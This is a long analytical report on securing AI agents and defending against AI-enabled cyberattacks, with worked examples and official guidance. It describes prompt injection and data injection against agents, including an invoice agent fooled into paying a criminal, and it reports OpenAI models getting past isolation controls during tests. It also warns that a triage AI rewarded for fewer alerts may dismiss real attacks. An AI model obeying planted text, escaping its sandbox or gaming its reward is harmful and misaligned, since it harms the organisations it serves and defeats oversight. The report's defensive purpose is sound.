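PIGuard, a filter, appeared to stop every attack until the attacks were adapted. The filters also did worst when the agent's actions depended on outside text, for example when the user asked it to do everything on a to-do list. An attack can then look like ordinary data, with no suspicious instruction for a filter to detect. Three defences that limit actions, including DRIFT, kept the attack success rate at or below 11% even on those tasks. The results varied by model, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash adapted attacks got past PIGuard 4.6% of the time and past DRIFT 9.0% of the time. Even so, the results on open-ended tasks are a good reason to put more effort into limiting what an agent can do than into filtering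 what it reads, since a limit on payments, for example, applies however an attacker words an email.

Limits also reduce how many ordinary tasks an agent completes. DRIFT lowered the share completed by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and by 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Filters have this drawback too, and PIGuard and ProtectAI cut completed tasks by a quarter to a half.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more selective defence. Before the agent starts, a model reads only the user's request and specifies where each sensitive value may come from. The recipient of a payment, for instance, might have to come from the request or the user's own records. When the agent later tries to pay, ordinary software checks whether the recipient appears in a permitted source and blocks the payment if it doesn't. On one benchmark, attacks succeeded 0.2–0.3% of the time. The agent on GPT-4o-mini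 completed 36.7% of ordinary tasks with the defence, compared with 46.7% without any defence. Xinhang Ma led both this study and *AutoDojo*, so an independent test would make the result more convincing.

Attackers can also plant false facts instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that planted instructions got past leading defences 0.0–0.7% of the time, while false data disguised as trusted data succeeded up to 50% of the time. A check on an agent's actions should therefore get its facts directly from a protected record, not from the model's output.

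### Setting up the agent

The approver first needs an inventory that lists the owner, model, tools, data and credentials of each of the organisation's agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a registry of approved agents that the organisation regularly compares with the agents running. Any agent or key missing from the registry gets no access. NIST's planned control overlays for agents should eventually help with the details.

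A threat model for one agent can fit on a page. It lists everyone whose text the agent could read, including strangers who send email, and the worst harm each tool could cause. David C suggests assuming that an attacker has direct access to those tools. If that access would be intolerable, the agent needs fewer tools or tighter limits on them.

Each agent should have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys. An agent that borrows an employee's login gets all of that employee's access, and the logs can't show which of the two acted. The agencies prefer credentials that expire when the job is done, because a thief can use a permanent key for months. (Identifiers that let other organisations recognise an agent are a separate problem.)

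An agent's permissions should cover only its task, and the system should check them at every request. If it checks only at start-up, an agent can keep using access after it has been revoked. Agents also shouldn't be able to change their own permissions or pass them to other agents without a record and an expiry date.

Organisations should treat an agent's tools with the same care as software suppliers. The agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions, partly because attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of real tools. An approved tool can still return text that contains instructions, so the agent should treat tool output as outside text too.

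Isolation limits the damage when the other measures fail. Organisations run each agent in a separate environment that can reach only the systems it needs, keep high-risk agents apart from the rest, and prevent agents from editing their own logs. The agencies illustrate the danger with an agent that installs security patches and has write access to every file. A dishonest employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both.

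The logs should record what the agent read, which tools it called, what it tried and failed to do, and any change in its permissions. This soon adds up to more text than anybody can read, so automated alerts should pick out the few events that matter. Refused actions are a good place to start. David C points out that an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an attack right, so failed tool calls may reveal it early.

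### An agent that reads email and pays invoices

Suppose a wholesaler wants an agent to handle the invoices that arrive in its accounts mailbox. A criminal posing as a regular supplier emails a plausible invoice for £18,400, claims to have changed banks, and asks for payment the same day to a new account, which the criminal controls.

In the weak design, the agent uses the finance manager's login. It can read the mailbox, edit supplier records and make payments of any size, and the only added protection is a filter on incoming email. The filter passes the message because it looks like an ordinary business notice. The agent updates the supplier's bank details, pays the invoice and reports a routine payment in its daily summary. The log records that the finance manager's account changed a record and paid a known supplier. Nobody notices until the real supplier asks for its money a month later.

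The strong design divides the work between an agent and an ordinary program. The agent reads the mailbox but has no access to payments or supplier records. It extracts the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and the account number, and passes them on in a fixed form. The program then looks for a matching purchase order and compares the account number with the one in the supplier's record. The numbers differ, so the program blocks the payment. This comparison stops the attack even if the message has completely fooled the agent.

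The program then sends the change of bank details to an employee, who phones the supplier on the number already on file. The log contains the message and its verified sender address, the account number the agent extracted, the account number on record, and the rule that blocked the payment. With this, the security team can search for other messages from the same sender and warn the supplier that somebody is impersonating it.

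Checking the sender would not have been enough if the criminal had broken into the supplier's real mailbox, because the email would have come from the correct address. A ROPE-style rule that accepted bank details from any verified supplier email would have allowed the payment, so the rule for this field should accept only the company's own record. The strong design can still fail if a dishonest employee edits that record, or if the person checking the change replies to the email instead of phoning. A fake invoice that used the supplier's genuine account could also get through if it matched an open order, but the money would go to the supplier, who could return it.

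### What human approval costs

The company could instead have a person approve every payment. If it receives 200 invoices a day and each takes two minutes to check properly, the checks take 6 hours 40 minutes a day, so the agent saves very little time. The reviewer will also get used to approving, because if 1 invoice in 5,000 is fraudulent, they will see one only about every 25 working days, after approving thousands of good ones.

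Reviewing only the exceptions helps with both problems. Suppose fixed rules send the reviewer 10 invoices a day, including any with changed bank details, a new supplier or an unusually large amount. Checking them takes 20 minutes. If the rules catch the fraudulent invoice, it is now 1 in 250 of those the reviewer sees, so the reviewer has more reason to look closely.

ASD's ACSC and its partners want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They suggest sorting actions by their likely impact and whether they can be reversed. They would allow several agents to approve medium-risk actions. This costs less than human approval, but agents built on the same model may all be misled by the same false email.

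Approvers also need information that doesn't come from the agent. Dziemian and colleagues generally counted an attack as successful only if the agent's final reply also hid it, and competitors still succeeded 8,648 times. A reviewer who saw only the agent's summary would have approved the wholesaler's payment. The approval screen should show the old account number from the supplier's record next to the new one from the original message.

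There is little direct evidence on how often people approve agents' requests out of habit. The closest official warnings are about industrial settings, where agencies worry that false alarms tire operators and that people who rely on AI overlook problems it fails to detect. A company can measure how often its own reviewers miss problems by occasionally adding a fake payment that should be rejected to the approval queue, with the bank connection disabled for that item, and counting how many reviewers catch it.

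### Stopping the agent and recovering

In a follow-up notice in July, ASD (2026) recommended having a way to interrupt or halt an agent. The safest method is to revoke its credentials and cut its network access from outside, because an agent that has gone wrong may not obey an instruction to stop. Another advantage of giving each agent its own identity is that stopping the agent doesn't lock out anyone else, as it would if the agent used the finance manager's login.

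The company can make recovery easier by holding approved payments until the end of the day, which slightly delays them but gives staff a few hours to cancel one. It should keep earlier versions of the agent's instructions, tools and settings so that it can restore a version that worked. It should also check the agent's stored memory, since a malicious instruction saved there could survive a restart. Somebody must still know how to pay invoices by hand while the agent is off.

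### Industrial control systems

Errors are harder to reverse in a power station or a water treatment plant. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from six other countries, covers the use of AI in computers that control physical equipment. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they can invent plausible but false information. Simpler predictive models may run close to the equipment, while language models usually belong in the business network and work on data exported to it.

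The guidance gives the example of a fictional plant that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. The plant sends sensor readings out to the AI system, which has no permanent connection back into the control network. The system can recommend a repair, and maintenance staff decide whether to carry it out. If a recommendation is wrong, the plant might replace a part too early, which is expensive but not dangerous in itself.

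An AI system that adjusts the equipment directly is much riskier, since a problem can escalate before the operators notice. CISA and its partners advise limiting such control when no person is involved, and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation. Operators need to practise running the plant by hand, or they may lose the skill. Some new equipment comes with AI built in, so buyers should ask whether they can turn the AI off and whether it works without a constant internet connection.

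### What evidence to ask for

A vendor's claim that its product blocks all prompt injection is worth very little, and David C advises buyers to beware of such claims. Before approving an agent, an assessor should ask for:

- an export of the agent's permissions from the live system, since the design document may be out of date
- results of attacks on this agent with its real tools, including how many attempts the testers made and whether they adapted them
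- the complete log of one blocked attack, from the incoming message to the refusal
- the time it took to stop the agent in a drill, and to restore an earlier version
- the number of approvals each reviewer handles, how many they refuse, and how many planted errors they catch

The number of attempts matters because a small test with no successful attacks proves little. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), which is high for a mailbox that anyone can write to. ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn that current evaluations only partly capture real conditions, and that agents may behave differently when tested. The assessor should repeat the tests whenever the model or its tools change, and when a much stronger model becomes available to attackers.

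Good test results can justify giving an agent more to read or more routine work, but not unlimited access to money, because some attacks will eventually succeed. If the wholesaler's payment software can't compare account numbers with a protected record, the approver should let the agent prepare the invoices and have people make the payments.

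## How organisations defend against attackers who use AI

An attacker can use AI agents against an organisation that uses no AI itself, so every network operator has to prepare for them. Between late October and early December 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, CISA and the FBI all published advice on how to do so, much of it old. Geller (2026), in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks*, reports that CISA still considers many of its longstanding practices critical. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the same point in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*.

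Standard measures work whichever tool the attacker uses. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026) attributes to ARTEX about 46% of the AI-enabled hacking infrastructure the agency found worldwide, so an organisation that could recognise only ARTEX would miss more than half of it.

### What each measure buys

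| Measure | What the defender gains | How new the advice is |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer internet-facing systems | Fewer ways in and less to patch | Standard |
| Faster fixes | Less time in which a known flaw works | Standard, with more attention to which flaws come first |
| Strong authentication | A stolen password is not enough | Standard for people, less so for machines |
| Separated networks | One lost machine does not mean losing them all | Standard |
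| Automatic containment | Minutes instead of hours | The biggest change |
| Tested backups | A way to recover | Standard |
| Human sign-off on payments | A deceived AI tool cannot send money by itself | An old rule for a new kind of tool |

To reduce its exposure, an organisation first needs to know which of its systems are exposed. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes attackers finding systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals, old applications and software that one department set up for itself. An inventory drawn up from memory would probably miss these systems too. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide from a 90-day campaign called Countershift, therefore suggests scanning the organisation's own internet addresses from outside and comparing the results with the inventory and with what its IT provider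 monitors. CISA does such scans free for US government agencies and critical infrastructure organisations.

Many organisations decide which flaws to fix first by severity score. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) advises starting instead with weaknesses on a path to critical systems or sensitive data, because AI-enabled attackers quickly link several minor misconfigurations. For example, a flaw rated 5 out of 10 on a customer portal that stores a password for the payroll system is more urgent than one rated 9.8 on a test server with no connection to anything important. CISA also recommends ranking fixes by risk, and removing or shielding any system that the organisation cannot patch promptly.

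CISA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security both recommend phishing-resistant multifactor authentication. The method requires a second proof of identity that works only on the genuine site, such as a hardware key, so a fake login page cannot pass it on. Storm-0940's 2,900 password guesses a minute would achieve little against accounts protected this way. For programs, which also have accounts and digital keys but cannot tap a hardware key, the FBI advises replacing permanent credentials with short-lived ones that cover a single task.

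Network separation limits what an intruder can reach after getting in. CISA wants public-facing equipment to have access only to the internal resources it needs. The FBI reports that security software blocked several attempts by ARTEX users to reach the servers that control a network's accounts, which is some evidence that ordinary defences still work. But the attackers had searched the network for Windows machines without that software, so a few unprotected computers can undo much of the benefit.

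The Canadian agency also recommends keeping tested backups offline or otherwise protected, and the FBI's Countershift guide adds that nobody should be able to alter them. Surprisingly, CISA's alert does not mention backups, though restoring a backup does not help with data that an attacker has already copied.

The FBI advises having a person check before any internal AI tool that reads outside material starts a payment or alters a record. Applied strictly, this advice could bring back the 200 daily checks that made the wholesaler's invoice agent hardly worth having. It is more practical to read it as asking people to check only the exceptions. A company without AI tools still needs someone to phone the supplier when bank details change, because AI has made false invoices easier to write.

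The agencies differ most on containment. CISA asks organisations to designate people who may take preapproved and tested actions, and the Canadian agency wants them to decide in advance who can isolate an account or network. The FBI goes further and recommends that core actions, such as revoking a stolen credential, run automatically and that staff review them afterwards.

### A three-hour time budget

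Some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Suppose such an attack begins at 18:00 on a Tuesday. The intruder sets off an alert by breaking into the first machine at 18:30, and gains administrator access at 21:00.

| Response to the alert | Machine isolated | Compared with privileged access |
|---|---|---|
| A team opens alerts at 09:00 and investigates for an hour | 10:00 on Wednesday | 13 hours too late |
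| An on-call employee with authority to act takes 30 minutes | 19:00 | 2 hours to spare |
| Software acts within 5 minutes | 18:35 | 2 hours 25 minutes to spare |

The morning team could isolate the machine in time if it happened to open the alert within 90 minutes. If attacks began at random hours and the team worked every day, the chance of that would be 1.5 ÷ 24, or about 6%. If nobody works at weekends, an alert on Friday evening waits more than 60 hours.

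Against the three-hour deadline, the on-call employee does nearly as well as the software, and a rota costs less than a new security product. But the intruder may have moved to another machine before the employee acts. The FBI cites one security firm's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first system they reached. At that pace, the intruder in the example reaches a second machine at 18:59, a minute before the employee acts. Isolating the first machine would then leave the intruder on the second, so the employee also has to revoke any credentials the intruder has used.

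Disabling an account blocks new sign-ins but may leave open sessions running, which defenders can easily miss. An attacker who is already signed in can then carry on. The FBI suggests testing for this by signing in to a practice account, disabling it, and checking whether the session ends while other users can still work.

All of this depends on an early alert. ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, which the FBI says may trigger alerts, so at present much of the delay is probably on the defender's side. With a quieter attacker, the alert might come only after the attacker has gained privileged access, and a five-minute response would help much less.

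### When isolation is the mistake

Automatic containment will sometimes disconnect a machine that nobody has attacked. Whether that is acceptable depends on the machine, as a calculation with invented figures illustrates.

Suppose 2% of alerts of a certain type are real attacks, and each unstopped attack costs £500,000. Ignoring one of these alerts then has an expected cost of £10,000 (0.02 × £500,000). Wrongly isolating an office laptop costs perhaps £100 in lost work, so software should isolate laptops without human approval. Wrongly isolating the server that takes customers' orders costs £120,000. Since 98% of the alerts are false, isolating the server has an expected cost of about £118,000 (0.98 × £120,000), far more than ignoring the alert.

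Automatically isolating the order server saves money on average only if at least 19% of the alerts are real (120,000 ÷ (120,000 + 500,000)). Even this threshold is too low, because the alternative to isolating a server at once is rarely to do nothing. If somebody can check the alert within ten minutes, waiting for them costs much less than £10,000.

The FBI recommends starting with narrow actions that staff can reverse, such as ending one user's session or limiting repeated requests to a portal. Each action should have a review time and someone assigned to undo it. The person responsible for an essential service still decides whether to take it offline, writes down the conditions for doing so beforehand, and names a substitute. Mboizi (2026), in *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response*, also highlights the question of who may approve an interruption to critical services.

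The exercise the FBI suggests can be done in a week. The organisation picks one service, such as a customer portal, and one everyday task, such as paying a bill. It triggers two protections in turn and repeats the task after each. It would then learn before an attack that, for example, isolating a server also stops the warehouse's label printers.

At a hospital or a water plant, a wrong decision may injure someone, so a calculation in pounds is a poor guide. The FBI notes that a restricted mode is safer than a full stop for some industrial and safety systems. An attacker who works out what triggers isolation might set it off to shut down a business. Limiting how many machines the software may isolate before a person takes over would reduce that danger, but it would slow the response to a real attack that had spread.

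### The disclosure race

When a software maker releases a fix, attackers can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw, and use it against anyone who has not installed the update. Researchers therefore usually report flaws privately and keep quiet until the fix is ready. The FBI cites one firm's finding that attackers begin scanning for a vulnerability within 15 minutes of its announcement. Scanning isn't yet an intrusion, but an organisation that patches once a week stays exposed for an average of three and a half days after a fix is released.

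Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* notes that AI can help defenders test their software but can also help attackers find and exploit flaws sooner, which may leave organisations less time to respond. For example, if researchers used AI to find a critical flaw in software that many websites depend on, and news of it spread before a fix was ready, attackers would know roughly where to look and could use their own AI agents to search for it.

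A site owner with no patch to install can do little except limit access to the site, but a few hours of reduced service is better than losing control of the server.

It may be impossible to tell afterwards whether such a shutdown was necessary. If nobody reports mass exploitation, the precautions may have prevented it, the flaw may have been hard to use on real sites, or some intrusions may have gone unnoticed. The owner has to act without knowing any of this, so it helps to decide beforehand how serious a leak must be to justify restricting the site.

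A fix released without proper testing can break the systems it should protect. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update reached customers everywhere before anyone noticed the fault, though it was not a repair for a flaw under attack. Installing an update on a few machines some hours before the rest catches the worst failures. A temporary block can protect the remaining machines in the meantime. The FBI warns that such a block can also break something the service depends on and hide the need for a permanent fix, so the organisation should record when the fix is due.

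### The US vulnerability clearinghouse

AI-assisted searches for software flaws produce more reports than maintainers are used to, and two companies' models may well find the same flaw in the same week. The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A clearinghouse generally gathers reports from many finders, removes duplicates, ranks the rest and reports each flaw to whoever can fix it. It can also agree on a release date for the fix, so that large operators are ready to install it.

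It is unclear what the clearinghouse has done so far. According to *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, a notice from the law firm Cooley, many of the order's actions were due within 30 to 60 days, which means early August at the latest. The clearinghouse is not among the six resources for defenders listed in CISA's alert of 30 November. The omission is weak evidence of inactivity, since much of the clearinghouse's work would be with software makers and under embargo.

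Even a well-run clearinghouse would not write or install the fixes. If it gets many more flaws repaired, operators will have more updates to test each month and will be more tempted to skip the testing. It would also hold a list of serious unfixed flaws, which would make it a very attractive target for intelligence services. A single leak could expose hundreds of these flaws, so the clearinghouse needs security closer to that of a frontier developer's model weights than to that of an ordinary government database.

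### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Several official bodies think attackers are gaining more from AI for now. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* says AI makes weaknesses easier and faster to find and exploit in the near term, but expects strong improvements in defence later. Futurescot reports an NCSC warning that frontier AI could shift the balance towards attackers. In December the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* called recent progress a major step change.

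The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, by Dave Chismon, argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. Chismon cites security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political, because defenders have to persuade people. An attacker's agent can fail against most of its targets and still succeed, as Storm-0940's did. But if a defender's agent wrongly shuts down the order server, it causes the kind of damage it was meant to prevent, so someone has to approve which systems it may act on.

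History gives some reason to think defenders can adapt to attackers who use AI. According to a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, easy-to-use hacking tools such as Metasploit raised similar fears in the 2000s. Attackers did use them, but so did serious defenders, and the tools became standard for both. The commentary predicts that AI will expose some organisations for a while before defenders catch up. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Metasploit still needed a skilled person to decide each step.

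Defenders benefit from the wide reach of a supplier's fix, and they can also examine their own source code and networks before an attacker sees them. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which covers joint work with the NCSC, lists hardening systems and improving threat detection among the ways defenders can use AI. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* reports that Google has disrupted the first campaign in which attackers used a zero-day exploit developed by AI.

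Using AI to find software flaws helps only organisations that can fix them. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports the agency's warning that an AI search can make security worse if a team has no process for dealing with the results. For example, a team that receives 40 flaws a week but can fix only 10 adds 30 to its backlog every week, and the dangerous ones may be among those left unfixed. The NCSC says most organisations should put patching known flaws and controlling access ahead of worrying about zero-days.

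Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, takes a position between the two camps. In the paper that Computer Weekly discusses, he argues that cyberattacks have caused harm but no catastrophe partly because advanced code that helps attackers can usually help defenders too. He thinks AI may upset this balance, though years of sustained effort could preserve it. For now, he worries most that powerful tools are reaching new actors.

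In August 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other signatories wrote that there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences, as CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reports. Some of these companies sell both the models and the defences, so they stand to gain from a sense of urgency, but the agencies have given similar warnings.

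Nearly all of this is argument and forecast. The autumn's caseload figures can't show whether AI favours attackers or defenders, partly because they leave out the attacks that better defences prevented. Most plausibly, the balance differs between organisations. AI probably favours a software maker or large bank that can get a fix installed within days of a flaw being discovered, and favours the attacker where that takes months.

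### Organisations that cannot patch quickly

The town council with the old mail server belongs to the second group. If a contractor installs its updates once a month, a new flaw stays unpatched for about 15 days on average. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security points out that AI-enabled tools let attackers choose targets by what is exposed and vulnerable, so the council's small size doesn't protect it.

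*FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks* (Sanders, 2026) reports that the FBI's Countershift initiative runs until 1 March, involves all 55 FBI field offices and covers small shops and local police as well as the largest companies. *Examining FBI's New "Countershift" Cyber Resilience Initiative* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes John Strand, who owns a security firm, as saying that little usually comes of these campaigns. He considers the recommendations solid but says municipalities need money to carry them out. In Britain, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* says "tech on the cheap" has left organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment.

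If the council has no new money, its best option is to reduce what it has to patch. It could replace its own mail server with a large provider that installs updates itself, turn on strong authentication, and keep one backup offline. It should also ask its contractor what the monitoring service blocks automatically, what it only reports, and whether anyone is authorised to isolate a machine at night. If no one is, the council, like the morning team, can't isolate a machine until morning, even if its contract promises round-the-clock monitoring.

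A shared provider will almost certainly patch faster than the council, but an attacker who breaks into it may reach thousands of customers. In the ConnectWise case, the FBI first wrote that the compromise enabled access to more than 2,250 customer environments, then wrote in a later guide that attackers attempted to sign in to that many. Even attempted sign-ins on that scale make the provider's security a public concern. Moving to a shared provider is still sensible for a council that can't maintain its own server, provided that the council keeps a copy of its data where the provider's administrators cannot delete it.

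## How AI-enabled attacks can be detected across many organisations

When attackers go through a shared provider, each customer sees only a small part of the attack. A council that uses a large provider for its email might notice one administrator signing in at three in the morning, which could be a contractor working late. If 200 other customers had the same sign-in that night, a contractor would be an unlikely explanation, but nobody could see that pattern without comparing the customers' logs.

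AI agents are likely to make it harder for each victim to interpret the part of an attack it sees. Security software mostly looks for indicators of compromise, such as the fingerprint of a known malicious file, or for activity that is unusual on that network. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to weaken both methods by varying their code and tactics and by keeping their activity below the level that triggers an alarm. They cite PROMPTFLUX, a malware family that Google's threat researchers documented in 2025. It uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its entire code every hour, so a fingerprint shared by one victim may be useless to the next an hour later. Attackers' agents can also use the same administrative tools as an organisation's own agents.

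AI companies also see only part of an attack when the attackers split the work between models, as in the Mexican case. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, Llama 70B and Claude 3 Opus together produced malicious code 43% of the time, compared with 3% when the models were used alone. In another real campaign, the attackers used DeepSeek's open model for reconnaissance and Claude for the harder steps, so Anthropic could see only those steps.

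Most organisations that share information about attacks cover one industry or one country. In the United States, an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) usually serves one sector, such as finance or healthcare. If an attacker breaks into a bank, a clinic and a council on the same night, three different bodies may receive the reports.

### Three separate questions

Investigators have to establish whether an event is an attack, whether the attacker used AI, and whether several incidents are linked. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

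| Question | Evidence that helps | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an attack? | Use of a stolen password; contact with a system that nobody needs | A faulty update, a penetration test, an employee's mistake |
| Did the attacker use AI? | Replies at machine speed; an AI company's records | An ordinary script, or an agent that slows down to look human |
| Are the incidents linked? | The same stolen credential, supplier or unusual sequence of steps | Unconnected attackers who use the same public tool |

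The victim should first establish whether there has been a break-in, because it has to isolate the machine whether a person or an AI agent was responsible. Knowing whether an agent was involved matters more to AI companies, which may be able to close an account, and to governments that want to know how the threat is changing. The remedy depends on whether the attack is linked to others, since one supplier may be able to cut off linked attacks for everyone.

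A 2026 case shows how different organisations can hold different parts of the information needed to understand an attack. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, said that an autonomous AI agent had reached its production systems and accessed some internal datasets and credentials. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) also reports OpenAI's statement that its models got past isolation controls during security tests in July and compromised Hugging Face's systems. If both companies were describing the same intrusion, as seems likely, Hugging Face could tell that an agent had broken in, but only OpenAI's records could show that it came from a test rather than a criminal.

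### Detection-in-depth

In May 2026 Mittelsteadt and colleagues proposed a strategy called "detection-in-depth". They assume that no single tool or organisation can reliably detect AI agents, so defenders need several overlapping ones. Some should generate new signals, some should interpret them, and some should combine signals from different organisations.

The strategy builds on modelling by Lohn, who found that even modest improvements in detection can sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success. Barriers help partly because they force an agent to try again, and each attempt gives defenders another chance to notice it. If an agent makes 20 attempts on its way through a network, and defenders have an independent 5% chance of noticing each one, it gets through unseen 36% of the time (0.95<sup>20</sup>). Raising the chance of detection to 10% per attempt cuts this to 12%. The benefit is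 smaller if one blind spot hides every attempt, so the layers of defence have to work in different ways.

| Mechanism | Who would run it | What it mainly helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | AI providers issue them; hospitals, banks and other essential services check them | Which agent acted, and for whom |
| Decoys | Cloud companies, researchers, network operators, intelligence agencies | That an attack is under way, and sometimes that it involves AI |
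| AI triage of alerts | Each organisation's security team | Which alerts are real attacks |
| Common alert format | An industry body at first, later a standards body | Whether an attack matches one that others have seen |
| Signal exchange | AI and cloud companies, perhaps with government funding | Whether incidents are linked |

### Identifiers for agents

An agent identifier is a credential that an agent presents to every outside service it uses. A registry confirms that the identifier is genuine and still valid. The identifier also comes with information about the agent, such as its underlying model, its permitted tasks and the people responsible for it.

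Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a fictional hospital whose agent submits insurance claims. The insurer checks the agent's identifier and lets it in. When the agent also requests a patient's past records, the insurer sees that this is outside the agent's permitted tasks, blocks it and contacts the hospital. The hospital checks its logs and finds that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent. Other health companies can then search their own logs for the same identifier.

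Identifiers would help most with hijacked agents of this kind. An attacker who runs a private model has no reason to register it, and an agent that uses an ordinary web browser can look like a person. An attacker could also steal an identifier, change identifiers often, or keep a hijacked agent within its permissions.

A missing identifier can also suggest that a request is malicious, but only if most legitimate agents have one. Suppose 1 in 1,000 automated requests to a bank is malicious and carries no identifier. If 90% of the legitimate requests carry one, about 100 legitimate requests remain unidentified, so roughly 1 in 100 unidentified requests is malicious. If only 20% carry one, the figure is 1 in 800, which is hardly better than the 1 in 1,000 among all requests.

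Voluntary adoption may therefore be too slow. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that governments require or subsidise identifiers in essential services, starting with healthcare and finance, where regulators already oversee security. Companies first need to agree on a format, because several incompatible ones are in development. Current schemes are also better at verifying who operates an agent than what it is allowed to do.

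### Decoys

A decoy, or honeypot, is a fake server, file or password that looks useful to an attacker. Employees and customers have no reason to touch it, so it produces almost no false alarms. At the software company Grafana Labs, an attacker stole a set of cloud credentials that included a decoy. When the attacker tested the credentials, the decoy immediately alerted the company.

Palisade Research set up a fake server to detect AI agents and hid instructions in the text it displays to anyone who connects. A language model may follow these instructions, while a conventional program ignores them and a person is unlikely to obey. Palisade also measured response times, because agents reply much faster than people. By early 2026 it had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts and identified 14 possible AI agents, three of them confirmed by both tests.

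These results suggest that fully autonomous attacks on random internet servers were rare at the time. They are much weaker evidence about attackers who choose their targets, because most of the server's traffic was probably opportunistic scanning. The method also doesn't detect people who use AI for only part of an attack. The count predates the ARTEX campaigns of autumn 2026, so it doesn't show how common AI-enabled attacks had become by then.

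Larger networks of decoys can collect more data on attacks and respond faster. Amazon's MadPot has tens of thousands of sensors that imitate cloud services, and it can turn a newly identified threat into protective rules within 30 minutes. Mittelsteadt and colleagues estimate that such a network costs $11 million to $30 million a year. Palisade's decoy cost about $8,000 to set up and $2,000 a year to run. A small organisation could spread fake passwords and files around its network for about $1,200 a year.

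Decoys work well against people. In one experiment, 130 professional penetration testers attacked a network of real and fake systems and sent 52% of their commands to the fake ones. Those who had merely heard there might be decoys worked more slowly and made less progress.

AI agents may become harder to catch with decoys, because they could test a system for signs that it is fake or delay their replies to look human. Once a popular attack tool can recognise a type of decoy, all its users can avoid it immediately, whereas human know-how spreads more slowly. Attackers can also feed decoys false information. In one case they planted the web addresses of legitimate security companies, and other defenders then blocked those companies. A decoy can confirm an attack, but it detects only attackers who touch it, so an untouched decoy does not show that a network is safe.

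### AI triage of alerts

More signals help only if someone examines them. One study that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite found that security teams receive 4,484 alerts a day on average and leave 67% of them unreviewed. In some organisations, as many as 99% of alerts are false.

AI triage uses a language model to gather the records around an alert, assess whether it looks like an attack and rank alerts for human review. In a controlled test, analysts with this help were more accurate and finished investigations 45–61% faster than those without it. In a simulated exercise, an experimental system called CyberAlly halved the number of alerts that needed human review and cut the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes.

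These are large gains, but they would not clear the backlog. A team that reviews 33% of 4,484 daily alerts gets through about 1,480. If AI halves the number of alerts that need review to 2,242, the team still leaves about 760 unread, or 34%. Ninety minutes is also too slow against an intruder who reaches a second machine in 29 minutes.

The AI can also make mistakes that are hard to notice. If its designers reward it for reducing alerts, it may dismiss real attacks. Prompt injection through a log or file name could also cause it to classify an attack as harmless. A team should therefore have people check a random sample of the dismissed alerts. Defenders may still have little choice but to use AI. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that critical infrastructure without AI-enabled defences would face automated attacks on a scale that people cannot handle.

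Attacks are also difficult to detect at industrial sites because the same alarm can mean an attack, a broken pump or a normal change in pressure. Only 26% of practitioners at these sites rate their ability to detect attacks on industrial equipment as highly effective. AI could help operators interpret these alarms without controlling any equipment itself, but this use is still mostly experimental.

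Triage mainly helps each organisation understand its own alerts. An organisation needs information from others to find out whether an attack is part of a larger campaign.

### Company threat reports and a common format

AI companies publish some of this information in threat reports. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, matching their activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Anthropic says the results cast doubt on the assumption that an attacker's technical skill or range of methods indicates how dangerous they are. This makes sense if a model can supply skills its user lacks.

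The 832 accounts may belong to fewer than 832 attackers, since one person can open several accounts. The count also excludes anyone Anthropic failed to catch and anyone who used another company's model. It shows that misuse is common enough to study, but it doesn't measure the total amount of misuse.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues find several faults in the reports that AI companies have published. Companies often name a product without saying which version of the model the attacker used. They seldom include the technical details that defenders need to search their own networks. Anthropic claimed that AI did 80–90% of the work in the September 2025 campaign, but did not explain how it measured this or whether the figure includes the human effort that went into building the attack system. Reports also arrive late. Anthropic published its account of that campaign in November, and OpenAI issues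 reports every few months.

A common alert format would require companies to state the model version, the degree of automation, the affected platforms, the severity and the recommended defences. The alerts should be machine-readable so that security teams can automatically compare them with their own logs.

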